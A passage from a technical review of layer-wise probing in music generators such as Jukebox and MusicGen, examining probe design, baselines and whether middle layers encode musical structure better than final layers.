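# Layer-wise probing of generative music models: do middle layers encode musical structure better than output layers?

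## Music generators, their layers and the probes that read them

A music generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of music to produce new music, as sound or as a list of notes. Each layer of the network takes in the previous layer's output and computes a new list of numbers, called activations. Layer-wise probing tests which musical properties can be predicted from each layer's activations. To test for key, for example, a researcher feeds in music whose key is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the key from them. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probe's score changes with depth. Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021), in *Codified Audio Language Modeling Learns Useful Representations for Music Information Retrieval*, found the highest average scores around the middle of a generator called Jukebox,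 and the view that middle layers encode music best originated with that result.

### Audio codes and notes

CD-quality sound has 44,100 measurements a second, so a four-minute song contains about ten million numbers. Predicting them one by one would take an enormous amount of computation, so audio generators compress the sound first. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI's generator of that name does this. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a vector (a list of numbers). The system then finds the nearest vector in a codebook of 2,048 and keeps only its index, which serves as the audio code. A decoder network turns a sequence of codes back into sound. Jukebox works at three levels of compression. At the coarsest, each code covers 128 measurements, so one second of sound takes about 345 codes.

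A second network, much larger, learns to predict each code from the codes before it. Networks of this kind are autoregressive: they split the probability of a whole piece into a chain of next-code predictions,

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁).

The system generates music by sampling a code from the predicted probabilities, appending it to the input, and repeating. In Jukebox, two more networks fill in the finer levels before the decoder produces the sound. The probing studies of Jukebox examine the large network at the coarsest level.

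MusicGen, a generator from Meta, follows the same plan with a different codec, EnCodec. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, which uses several codebooks in sequence. The first approximates the encoder's vector, the second encodes the remaining error, and so on. According to *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), MusicGen uses four codebooks of 2,048 entries each, at 50 time steps a second. It predicts the four codes in parallel, with each finer code one time step behind the next coarser one.

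At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts half a second, which is 25 steps in MusicGen and about 170 in Jukebox. No single audio code corresponds to a beat, a chord or a key. If the network represents anything like these, it has to combine information from many codes.

Symbolic generators start from notes. Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, trained one called Aria on about 60,000 hours of piano recordings that software had transcribed into notes. Like a language model, Aria predicts symbols called tokens one at a time, as with audio codes. It uses three tokens for each piano note: one for instrument, pitch and loudness; one for the starting time within the current five-second segment; and one for the duration. Other symbolic models use ABC notation, which writes a score as plain text.

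The choice of input changes what a probe result means. Aria's input includes the pitch of every note, so a probe that recovers pitch from the activations reveals little. But Bradshaw and colleagues discard any key and tempo labels when they convert the files, so if a probe recovers the key from Aria's activations, either the network or the probe has computed it from the notes.

### Transformer layers and the residual stream

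Jukebox, MusicGen and Aria are all transformers, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. A transformer keeps one vector for every position in the sequence, here every time step or token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers with the same design but different parameters. Each layer has two main parts. Self-attention mixes information across positions by computing, for each one, a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the content. In a generator, a mask blocks the later positions because the network has to predict them. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Between these two parts, MusicGen adds a cross-attention part that brings in the user's text description.

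Each part adds its result to the vector that came in. Leaving aside some rescaling, and MusicGen's extra part, the vector at a given position after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ,

where aₗ is the output of self-attention and fₗ the output of the feed-forward part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever one layer has written stays there until another layer removes it. They saw hints in text models that some components do remove things, by adding the negative of what they read, perhaps because space in the vector is scarce. So a property can become harder to read further up the stack as well as easier.

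In most of the transformer studies, "the activations at layer l" means hₗ. In Jukebox, hₗ is a vector of 4,800 numbers at each of 72 layers. The small MusicGen has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024, *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*). The medium and large versions each have 48 layers, with vectors of 1,536 and 2,048 numbers respectively.

In MusicGen, a separate linear map for each codebook turns the final hidden vector into 2,048 scores, one for each possible next code. The system draws a code at random from the 250 most probable, and the EnCodec decoder turns the codes into sound once the whole sequence is complete. The final layer, the predictions and the sound are therefore distinct. Two runs that share a final-layer vector can continue differently, and a key that a probe reads poorly at the final layer may still be obvious to a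 listener.

### Diffusion generators

Diffusion generators do not write a piece from left to right. They start with noise over the full length of the piece and clean it up in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version, for images, on which much later work builds. In training, the system takes a clean example x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

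xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so xₜ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise ε. Generation starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse, subtracting a little of the predicted noise at each one. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the same network weights at every step.

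For music, the "clean example" is usually a compressed version of the sound, made of continuous numbers rather than the discrete codes used by Jukebox and MusicGen. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) represents 47 seconds of stereo as 1,024 vectors of 64 numbers each. A transformer denoises all the vectors together over 100 steps, and the text prompt enters through cross-attention in every layer. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) handles the text the same way and feeds the step t into the normalisation inside the layers. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid in which a language model drafts a plan with tempo, key and structure, and a diffusion transformer then renders the sound in as few as four to eight steps.

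A diffusion model runs the same layer once per denoising step, on cleaner material each time, so "layer 10" refers to a different set of activations at each step. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) probed ACE-Step 1.5 for the artist whose lyrics it was singing. It read ten layers at each of eight steps, giving 80 combinations of layer and step, whereas an autoregressive model would give a single curve across layers. When a diffusion network begins from noise, its audio vectors also contain nothing musical until the prompt or lyrics have entered, whereas researchers usually probe Jukebox by feeding it finished music and recording its activations.

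Diffusion models can also be trained on notes. *TASTE* (2026) trains an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on nearly the same piano tokens, in a format based on Aria's.

### The musical properties

The probing experiments draw on a small part of Western music theory. Tasks about pitch and harmony are called tonal tasks, and these include everything below except tempo.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
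|---|---|---|
| Pitch class | The name of a note, whatever its octave | Every C on a piano, high or low, has the pitch class C |
| Interval | The distance between two notes, in semitones | From C up to G is seven semitones, a perfect fifth |
| Chord root | The note that gives a chord its name | G in a G major chord |
| Chord quality | The pattern of intervals above the root | C–E–G is major, C–E♭–G is minor |
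| Key | A home note together with a scale | A minor |
| Mode | The type of scale, without the home note | A minor and D minor have the same mode |
| Tempo | The speed of the beat | 120 beats per minute, or two a second |
| Cadence | A chord sequence that closes a phrase | In C major, a G major chord followed by C major |

One note is enough to identify a pitch class, and one chord a chord quality. Identifying the key takes a longer passage, because a C major chord, for example, occurs in the keys of C, F and G major.

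Researchers also define the categories differently. Wei and colleagues distinguish seven modes, from Ionian (the ordinary major scale) to Locrian, while Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, distinguish only major and minor. Scores for "mode" are therefore not directly comparable between the two studies. Key usually has 24 classes, twelve home notes times two modes, but only 18 of them occur in the Bach chorales that Silberschein and colleagues used.

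### What a probe is

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed placing a separate linear classifier at every layer of a trained network. They worked with image classifiers. For a vector hₗ from layer l, the probe outputs

p = softmax(W hₗ + b).

The matrix W has one row of weights for each class, b is a constant for each class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probe predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts only W and b. The network stays frozen, so Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what happens there.

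A linear probe can only find properties that a flat boundary separates. If the vectors for major chords lie on one side of a plane and those for minor chords on the other, it succeeds; if the minor chords form a ball inside a shell of major ones, it fails, although the information is there. A probe with one hidden layer can draw curved boundaries:

p = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ hₗ + b₁) + b₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Wei and colleagues used this kind, with 512 hidden units, for their main results on Jukebox and MusicGen. It finds more, at the price of some doubt about who did the work. A flexible probe may compute a property from raw ingredients that the network never put together.

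Before probing, a clip with thousands of positions has to be reduced to a single vector, a step called pooling. Castellon and colleagues average the vectors over time, which reduces more than 10 gigabytes of activations for a 24-second clip to around a megabyte. Silberschein and colleagues take the vector at the last token of each bar. The choice of method can affect which properties are preserved.

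The score has to come from held-out data, meaning examples not used to train the probe. Wei and colleagues train on 70 per cent of their clips and divide the rest between validation and test. Held-out data is necessary because a large probe can easily memorize its training clips. In their note task, a 512-unit probe on Jukebox has some 2.5 million weights and only about 7,000 training clips. They split the tempo data more strictly, training the probe on the middle of the range and having it predict slower and faster tempos.

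For categories such as chords, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. When classes are equally common, chance is one divided by the number of classes, which gives 50 per cent for mode (major or minor), 8.3 per cent for twelve pitch classes and 1 per cent for the 100 artists of Vohra and colleagues. When classes are unequal, guessing can do better. If 60 per cent of the test bars were in major, a probe that always predicted "major" would score 60 per cent whatever the music. Silberschein and colleagues quote 50 per cent as chance for mode and warn that their classes may be imbalanced.

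Tempo is a number, so the probe predicts a number and the score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

Suppose three clips have tempos of 80, 100 and 120, and the probe predicts 90, 100 and 110. The squared errors sum to 200 and the squared distances of the true tempos from their mean sum to 800, so R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean, and negative for a probe that does worse than that.

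A probe score measures how easily a property can be read, which is not the same as how much information is present. Alain and Bengio make the point with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality: a layer that works only on the output of the layer below cannot add information about the original input. Yet in the image classifier ResNet-50, their probes' error rate fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. The later layers had rearranged what was already there into a form that a linear classifier could use. (In a transformer the theorem holds for the sequence as a whole. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.)

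That steady improvement does not necessarily carry over to music generators. Training pushed the last layer of ResNet-50 to separate the same classes that the probes tested. MusicGen's last layer is trained to help predict the next audio code, not to identify keys, so experiments are needed to find out how well a key probe works on it.

### Layer curves and the three questions

The following numbers are invented to illustrate a possible result for a five-layer generator. The probe classifies chord quality into four equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 25 per cent.

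| Layer | Relative depth | Held-out accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 72% |

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, which allows a comparison between Jukebox, with 72 layers, and MusicGen, with 24. In the five-layer example, layer 5 is the final layer, and layers 2, 3 and 4 are intermediate layers, meaning those between the first and the last. Layer 3 is the middle layer, at about half the depth. Layer 4 has the best score and is called the oracle layer because it can be identified only by testing every layer. An intermediate layer therefore beats the final one, but the middle layer is not the best, a distinction that reports of the real experiments often blur.

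The differences between layers also need to be larger than the sampling noise. With 200 test clips, each of these accuracies would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so layers 3 and 4 could well swap ranks on a new set of clips.

"Do middle layers encode musical structure better?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence:

- Can a probe read the property at all?
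- At which layer is it easiest to read?
- Does the generator use it at that layer?

Whether the property is decodable depends on how the best probe score compares with a baseline. The weakest baseline is chance. A stronger one is a probe trained on simple audio features, such as a chromagram, which records how much energy falls on each pitch class. If that probe scores as well as one trained on the network's activations, the activations add little. Control tasks train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, to test whether a high score could come from the probe's own capacity to learn rather than from what the activations encode.

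The curve of probe performance across layers shows which layers best encode musical structure, but only for the probe and pooling used. A different probe may well peak at another layer.

No curve can settle whether the generator uses the property, because the probe is an addition from outside and the network never sees its answer. For that, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching they run the network on one input x, replace the activations at layer l with those from a second input x′, and see whether the output moves towards what x′ would have produced. Silberschein and colleagues do this with pairs of Bach excerpts that differ in a single note. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction v to the activations during generation,

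h̃ₗ = hₗ + αv,

with α setting the strength, and check whether the music changes as intended. Patching and probing can disagree about the same layer. Since the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written, a chord may remain readable long after the last layer that made any use of it.

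## Jukebox in 2021: where the middle-layer claim in music began

Music information retrieval is the branch of computing that labels recordings, for instance by genre, key or mood. Labelled music is scarce, so researchers often train a large network on one task with plenty of labels and reuse its activations for tasks with few. In 2021 the first task was usually tagging, in which a network learns to predict the words people have attached to a song, such as "jazz", "violin" or "happy". Castellon and colleagues tested whether a generator such as Jukebox, which learns to predict the sound itself, would supply better activations than a tagger. They had to choose one set of activations to take from Jukebox, and the result about middle layers came from that choice.

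### From a clip to 4,800 numbers

They took the version of Jukebox with five billion parameters and no input for lyrics, and treated each clip as follows:

1. Convert the recording to 44,100 measurements a second and normalise it.
2. Run 24 seconds of it through Jukebox's encoder to obtain audio codes.
3. Feed the codes into the 72-layer transformer and record the activations at every layer.
4. Average each layer's activations over time.
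5. Keep the average from layer 36 and discard the others.

The 24 seconds correspond to the 8,192 codes that Dhariwal and colleagues gave the network at a time in training. Steps 4 and 5 are there because of the volume of data. One clip yields

24 seconds × 345 codes a second × 72 layers × 4,800 numbers ≈ 2.9 billion numbers,

or 11.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The tagging dataset alone has 25,860 clips, which would come to almost 300 terabytes. Averaging over time removes the first two factors and leaves 72 × 4,800 = 345,600 numbers per clip. Keeping a single layer leaves 4,800, and the whole tagging dataset then fits into half a gigabyte.

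Dhariwal and colleagues trained Jukebox with each song's artist, genre and length, and the clip's position in the song, as well as the audio. The network learned a vector for each artist and each genre, and the sum of the two came at the start of the sequence. Castellon and colleagues entered "unknown" for artist and genre and described every clip as the beginning of a one-minute song, so that differences between activations could come only from the audio. They had tried the true labels in early experiments, with little effect on the scores.

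### The layer curve

Studies of language models had found that the most reusable activations lie nearer the middle of the network, whereas in networks trained on labels they usually lie near the end. Jukebox is a language model over audio codes, so Castellon and colleagues expected its most reusable activations to lie nearer the middle too, and they tested this on four tasks.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Labelled examples |
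|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Which of 50 tags apply | 25,860 |
| Genre | One of ten genres | 930 |
| Key | One of 24 keys | 1,763 |
| Emotion | How positive and how intense the music feels | 744 |

Castellon, Donahue and Liang trained linear probes on different layers of Jukebox for four tasks and scored them on validation clips. They then normalised the scores and averaged them across the tasks. The average was highest around the middle of the network.

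They also tried two other ways of choosing layers. One took several layers spaced through the network, and the other built up a set of layers for each task, guided by how well a linear probe did with them. Neither worked better than layer 36 alone, which took less computation. The first 36 layers also fit on one graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, while the full 72 do not. Someone with a single card of that kind would have had a reason to stop at layer 36 even if the curve had been flat.

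The original evidence that a music generator's middle layers are better for probing than its last layers is therefore one averaged validation curve. The text gives no score for layer 72, and the main results use only layer 36, so they don't compare layers. The task-by-task search suggests that layer 36 was not a bad choice for any of the four tasks. If key had been far easier to read at layer 60, for example, a search that could pick layer 60 should have beaten layer 36. But the search could have missed a moderate advantage, because some of the datasets are small and a probe with more inputs overfits more easily.

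### What layer 36 scored

For the main results, Castellon and colleagues compared layer 36 with features from several other sources. For each source and task, they tried 216 training configurations, some with linear probes and some with a hidden layer of 512 units. They kept the configuration that did best on the validation clips and ran it on the test clips. The final scores may therefore come from a more flexible probe than the one used for the layer curve.

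| Features | Tagging | Genre | Key | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma (energy at each pitch class) | 48.1 | 32.8 | 56.5 | 17.6 | 38.7 |
| MFCC (coarse shape of the spectrum) | 58.0 | 44.8 | 14.6 | 37.2 | 38.7 |
| CLMR (a network that learned to match altered copies of a clip) | 62.8 | 68.6 | 14.9 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| MusiCNN (the best tagging network) | 64.5 | 79.0 | 12.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
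| Jukebox, layer 36 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

All scores are out of 100. The tagging and emotion columns each average two metrics, and the key score gives partial credit for near misses, such as naming the minor key that has the same notes as the correct major key.

Jukebox's average is 30 per cent higher than MusiCNN's, mostly because of key detection. Of the 16.3 points between the two averages, key detection contributes 13.5, emotion 2.1, and tagging and genre together 0.7. Jukebox's lead of 0.7 points in genre accuracy is too small to show a real difference, because an accuracy near 80 per cent would have a standard error of 1.3 points even if all 930 clips had been test clips.

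MusiCNN is a very weak baseline for key detection. It scores 12.8, while answering "F minor" every time scores 15.0. Castellon and colleagues attribute this to the tags it was trained on, none of which concern key. They suspect that CLMR failed because the altered copies it learned to match included transposed ones, so the training rewarded ignoring the key.

The chroma features are a better baseline than MusiCNN. They consist of 72 numbers per clip and involve no pre-trained network, yet a probe on them scores 56.5. Jukebox beats chroma by 10.2 points and MusiCNN by 53.9. The gain over chroma is decent evidence that layer 36 holds key in a more readable form than a plain count of pitch classes. But the two sets of features differ in size, 4,800 numbers against 72, and none of the comparisons used an untrained copy of Jukebox, which would have shown how much of the score comes from training.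 The best specialised key detector reached 79.6 on the same recordings, all of them electronic dance music.

### Four tasks in one average

An average over tasks can peak at a layer where no single task does. In an invented example, a key probe scores 55, 75 and 80 at layers 18, 36 and 54, and a genre probe scores 80, 75 and 55 at the same layers. The averages are 67.5, 75 and 67.5, so the average peaks at layer 36 even though neither probe scores highest there.

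Later work on other networks supports this concern. *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models* (2025) tested MusicFM, a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of a recording. Its lower layers did better at recognizing singers and instruments, while its higher layers did better at genre and song structure. The final layer was usually not the best. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoregressive generators perform best on tonal tasks towards their deepest layers. The study did not include Jukebox, but if Jukebox resembles the generators it tested, its curve for key alone would peak later than the four-task average.

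The normalisation matters too, but the text gives no formula for it. If it rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1, a task whose scores hardly change between layers would count as much in the average as one whose scores change a lot, and small random differences would be magnified.

"Musical structure" suggests chords, keys and phrases, but only one of the four tasks, key detection, is of that kind. The other three, which account for three quarters of the curve, concern style and mood. They seem to depend heavily on timbre, because in the table MFCC features, which describe timbre and barely help with key detection, outperform chroma features on all three.

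Jukebox was trained with genre labels, which further complicates the genre result. Castellon and colleagues say that transfer from Jukebox should not count as unsupervised, "especially for downstream tasks like genre detection". Entering "unknown" as the genre during probing withholds the label for that clip, but the network could already have learned what each genre sounds like during training. Jukebox was not given key labels, so this concern barely applies to the key score.

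### Averaging over time

Shuffling a clip's vectors leaves their average unchanged, so the probe cannot recover any information from their arrangement. If each vector depended only on the chord sounding at that moment, a bar of C major followed by a bar of G major would give the same average as the two bars in reverse. In a transformer, each vector also depends on what came before, so some information about order can survive, but only to the extent that the individual vectors encode it.

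Averaging does little harm for key, which usually stays the same throughout 24 seconds. It does more harm for a melody or a cadence, because it discards the order of the notes or chords. Brief events also contribute little to the average. At 120 beats per minute, a chord that lasts one beat covers about 170 of the 8,192 vectors, or two per cent. A layer that marks such a chord only while it sounds would look worse than a layer that keeps a trace of it for the rest of the clip, even if the first layer marked it more clearly. The curve of probe accuracy across layers may therefore differ between averaged vectors and single moments.

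The average also gives equal weight to vectors with very different amounts of context. The vector at the first second reflects one second of music, while the vector at the end reflects all 24. For autoregressive models, Kanatas and colleagues avoid this in part of their analysis by taking the last vector, the only one that reflects the whole clip.

### Layer 53 for melody

The four tasks of 2021 each required one answer per clip, but a year later two of the three researchers returned to Jukebox with a task that requires an answer at every moment. In *Melody transcription via generative pre-training*, Donahue, Thickstun and Liang (2022) set out to transcribe the main melody of ordinary recordings, giving each note a pitch and a starting time. They built a dataset of 50 hours of music from user annotations on HookTheory, a song analysis website.

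They followed the 2021 pipeline with two changes. First, they averaged the vectors nearest to each sixteenth note (43 of them at 120 beats per minute) instead of averaging over the whole clip. This turns a recording into a sequence of vectors in musical time, preserving its order. Second, they used layer 53, at a relative depth of 0.74, instead of layer 36 because, they wrote, the deeper layer "improved transcription performance in our initial experiments". They published no scores by layer, so we don't know how large the improvement was or whether layer 60 or layer 72 would have done better still.

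A four-layer transformer then predicted from the sequence, for each sixteenth note, whether a melody note began there and at what pitch. Predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted notes that are correct with the share of true notes found. A note counted as found if its predicted start was within 50 milliseconds of the true start, and shifting the whole melody by an octave did not lower the score.

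| Input to the transcriber | F1 |
|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram (energy in each frequency band) | 0.514 |
| MT3, a network pre-trained on transcription | 0.550 |
| Jukebox, layer 53 | 0.615 |
| All three together | 0.623 |

The transcriber is far more powerful than a linear probe, and much of the accuracy comes from the transcriber itself. But it had the same design in every row, so Jukebox's lead of 0.101 over the spectrogram comes from the features. The gap was similar on ten songs from a separate collection, 0.744 against 0.631. Donahue and colleagues also noticed that the transcriber wrote fewer wrong notes with Jukebox's activations, and far fewer wrong notes outside the key.

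The 2022 study undermines the habit of treating layer 36 as the place where Jukebox keeps its musical knowledge, and the researchers who moved to layer 53 were the same ones who had recommended layer 36. Their choice of layer 53 doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the task, the pooling and the model trained on Jukebox's activations all changed at once, and any of them could have moved the best layer. Layer 53 is also still an intermediate layer.

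The hardware reason for stopping at the middle layer also weakened. *EDGE* (Tseng, Castellon and Liu, 2022) generates dances from Jukebox's activations, keeping 30 vectors a second so that the movements can follow the music. Its rewritten extraction code needed half the memory of earlier versions and processed a five-second clip in about five seconds. On songs from outside the dataset, human raters preferred the dances made with Jukebox's activations to those made with hand-crafted audio features.

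Later studies of Jukebox looked beyond layer 36. Wei and colleagues picked the layer by its probing score, though they still averaged over time. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) searched the 72-layer network for a spiral arrangement of pitches.

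## SynTheory: isolated notes, chords and tempos in Jukebox and MusicGen

Of the four tasks behind the 2021 layer curve, only key detection involved harmony, and all four used ordinary recordings. In a recording, many musical properties change together. If fast songs tend to have louder drums, for example, a probe can predict tempo from the drums' loudness. Wei and colleagues therefore generated SynTheory, a collection of about 105,000 short music clips, and used it to probe Jukebox and MusicGen for seven basic concepts of Western music theory.

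### Seven datasets

Wei and colleagues compare the clips to ear training, in which music students learn to recognise a single interval or chord before trying to pick one out of a piece. Each clip starts as a MIDI file, a standard format that stores notes as instructions for an instrument. A synthesizer plays the notes and chords on 92 of the 128 standard MIDI instruments, from grand piano to flute. The dataset leaves out the other 36, which are sound effects such as gunshots, instruments that sound several notes at once, and instruments with an unsteady pitch. For the two rhythmic concepts, five metronome-like sounds replace the instruments.

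| Concept | What varies | Clips | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 pitch classes × 9 octaves × 92 instruments | 9,936 | 8.3% |
| Intervals | 12 sizes × 12 roots × 92 instruments × 3 playing styles | 39,744 | 8.3% |
| Scales | 7 modes × 12 home notes × 92 instruments × 2 directions | 15,456 | 14.3% |
| Chords | 4 qualities × 12 roots × 92 instruments × 3 inversions | 13,248 | 25% |
| Chord progressions | 19 progressions × 12 keys × 92 instruments | 20,976 | 5.3% |
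| Tempo | 161 tempos × 5 sounds × 5 starting offsets | 4,025 | R² of 0 |
| Time signature | 8 signatures × 5 sounds × 10 offsets × 3 levels of reverb | 1,200 | 12.5% |

The chord set illustrates the design. Twelve roots and four qualities (major, minor, augmented and diminished) give 48 chords. Each chord has three inversions, which differ in which of its three notes is the lowest, so there are 144 ways of voicing a chord. With 92 instruments, that makes

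12 × 4 × 92 × 3 = 13,248 clips.

The chord repeats on every beat at 120 beats per minute and stays close to middle C. The probe classifies the chord's quality. Every quality occurs equally often with every root and every instrument, so neither the root nor the instrument alone predicts the quality.

Synthetic clips also come with exact labels. In the HookTheory dataset that Donahue and colleagues released, 68.7 per cent of the samples needed their annotations aligned more precisely with the sound. But Wei and colleagues call their synthetic clips "no substitute for real music data", and a single repeated chord is unlike most of the generators' training data.

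Later researchers have used SynTheory for other purposes. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) describes probes trained on it to find directions for steering MusicGen. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) used its notes, chords and tempos to test models that are meant to separate timbre from musical structure. They also turned the chord clips into an instrument task with 92 classes.

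### Probe settings

Wei and colleagues cut the audio to four seconds, ran it through each generator without any text, and averaged each layer's activations over time. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer. Jukebox's 72 layers and the 24, 48 and 48 layers of the three MusicGen models add up to 192, so seven concepts required 1,344 probes. To save computation, they gave every probe the same settings: one hidden layer of 512 units, a learning rate of 0.001 and a dropout of 0.5, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step. They chose these settings through a search at one fixed layer, which they do not identify. For each generator and concept, they report the score of the best layer, the oracle layer.

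For comparison, Wei and colleagues also probed the output of MusicGen's codec, just before the codec converts it into audio codes, and three kinds of handcrafted features (mel spectrograms, MFCCs and chroma features), both separately and combined. For the codec and the handcrafted features, they followed Castellon and colleagues in searching 216 combinations of settings and keeping the one that did best on the validation clips. Their released code likewise searches settings for these features and chooses a layer for the generators.

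The handcrafted features and the generators were therefore not probed in the same way. The handcrafted features were tested with 216 probe settings, and each generator layer with only one. The handcrafted features also kept more information about each clip. For the generators, the probe received only the average over time, while for the handcrafted features it received the average and standard deviation of both the features and their changes from one moment to the next.

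The generators' results, in turn, benefit from a choice among up to 72 layers. Wei and colleagues do not say whether they chose the layer by its validation score or its test score. If they used the test score, the results could be too high by chance. If all 72 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2.4 standard errors too high. That is 1.4 percentage points for notes, which have some 1,490 test clips, and about five points for time signatures, which have only 180. The real effect would be smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes.

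### The scores

| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen medium | MusicGen large | MusicGen's codec | Mel spectrogram | MFCC | Chroma | Handcrafted, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.467 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.897 | 0.370 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
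| Chords | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.988 | 0.863 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.723 | 0.872 | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Tempo (R²) | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.785 | 0.923 | 0.847 | 0.947 |
| Time signature | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.827 | 0.688 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.715 | 0.878 | 0.936 |

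Probes decode all seven concepts from both generators better than chance, but the results are much less impressive when compared with handcrafted features. Together, these features average 0.936, which is higher than the medium and large MusicGen models and only 0.014 below the small one.

Chroma features alone beat every version of MusicGen on notes, scales and chords. The lead on chords is at most half a percentage point, or about ten clips out of 1,990, which could be chance. The leads of 6 to 10 points on notes and 4 to 13 points on scales are too large to be chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that MusicGen does worse on notes because isolated notes are rare in real music. The range of the notes may also matter, since the nine octaves start at MIDI note 0 (about 8 Hz) and 21 of the 108 pitches lie below the lowest key on a piano.

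Chroma features do worse on intervals, at 0.820. A simple explanation is that they ignore octaves. From C up to F is a fourth and from F up to C is a fifth, but both contain the same two pitch classes. A probe given only the pitch classes would have to guess between two intervals in every case except the tritone and the octave, and would be right 58 per cent of the time (7 in 12). The chroma probe did better than that, so it must have had another cue, such as timing or overtones. Wei and colleagues instead group intervals with chord progressions as concepts that change over time, which chroma features capture less well. But in a third of the interval clips the two notes sound together, and the mel spectrogram, which is no better suited to change over time, scores 0.995.

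Chord progressions, tempo and time signatures account for 94 per cent of Jukebox's total lead over the combined handcrafted features. Progressions are the most informative of the three, because the order of the chords matters. Six of the ten major-key progressions use the same four chords, I, IV, V and vi, in different orders. The numerals give each chord's position in the key, with capitals for major chords and small letters for minor ones. Two of the minor-key progressions also differ only in order. A probe that identified every chord but not their order could score at most about 68 per cent. Jukebox reaches 97 per cent and the small MusicGen 94, even though averaging over time discards the order of the vectors, so the individual vectors must contain information about what came before.

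Even the progression scores need some caution, because the clips probably contain helpful cues other than harmony. MFCCs carry little information about pitch and score only 0.370 on scales, but they reach 0.872 on progressions. Two of the 19 labels also describe the same chords, since vi–IV–I–V in C major and i–VI–III–VII in A minor are both A minor, F, C, G. If the two versions sounded identical, no probe's expected accuracy could exceed 18/19, or 94.7 per cent. Jukebox scores higher, so the versions probably differ in register.

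The codec's scores suggest that much of MusicGen's probing performance comes from the transformer. The score rises from 0.330 with the codec to 0.942 with the small MusicGen transformer for progressions, and from 0.383 to 0.949 for scales. Self-attention can combine notes from different moments, while the codec mostly describes the sound at one moment. But the codec supplies only 128 numbers per clip, compared with 1,024 from the transformer, and the number of inputs can itself affect the score. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues trained linear probes on the chord clips, which scored 46 per cent with a structure vector of 1,024 numbers but only about chance with vectors of 12 and 16 numbers. Those vectors came from different models, so size may not be the only cause. An untrained copy of MusicGen, with the same 1,024 numbers, would have been a fairer comparison than the codec.

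### Recognising chords by their notes

For every concept except tempo, Wei and colleagues trained the probe on 70 per cent of the clips, and used 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for the test. They do not say how they assigned the clips. If the split was random, the training set would contain about

0.70 × 92 ≈ 64

of the 92 instrument versions of each chord voicing, and the test set about 14. The probability that a given voicing has no version at all in the training set is 0.3⁹², or about one in 10⁴⁸. The probe would therefore have seen every chord in the test already, with the correct label, on dozens of other instruments.

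A probe could then succeed by recognising which pitch classes are sounding and looking up the answer. The table it needs is short:

- There are 12 major, 12 minor and 12 diminished triads, each with its own set of three pitch classes.
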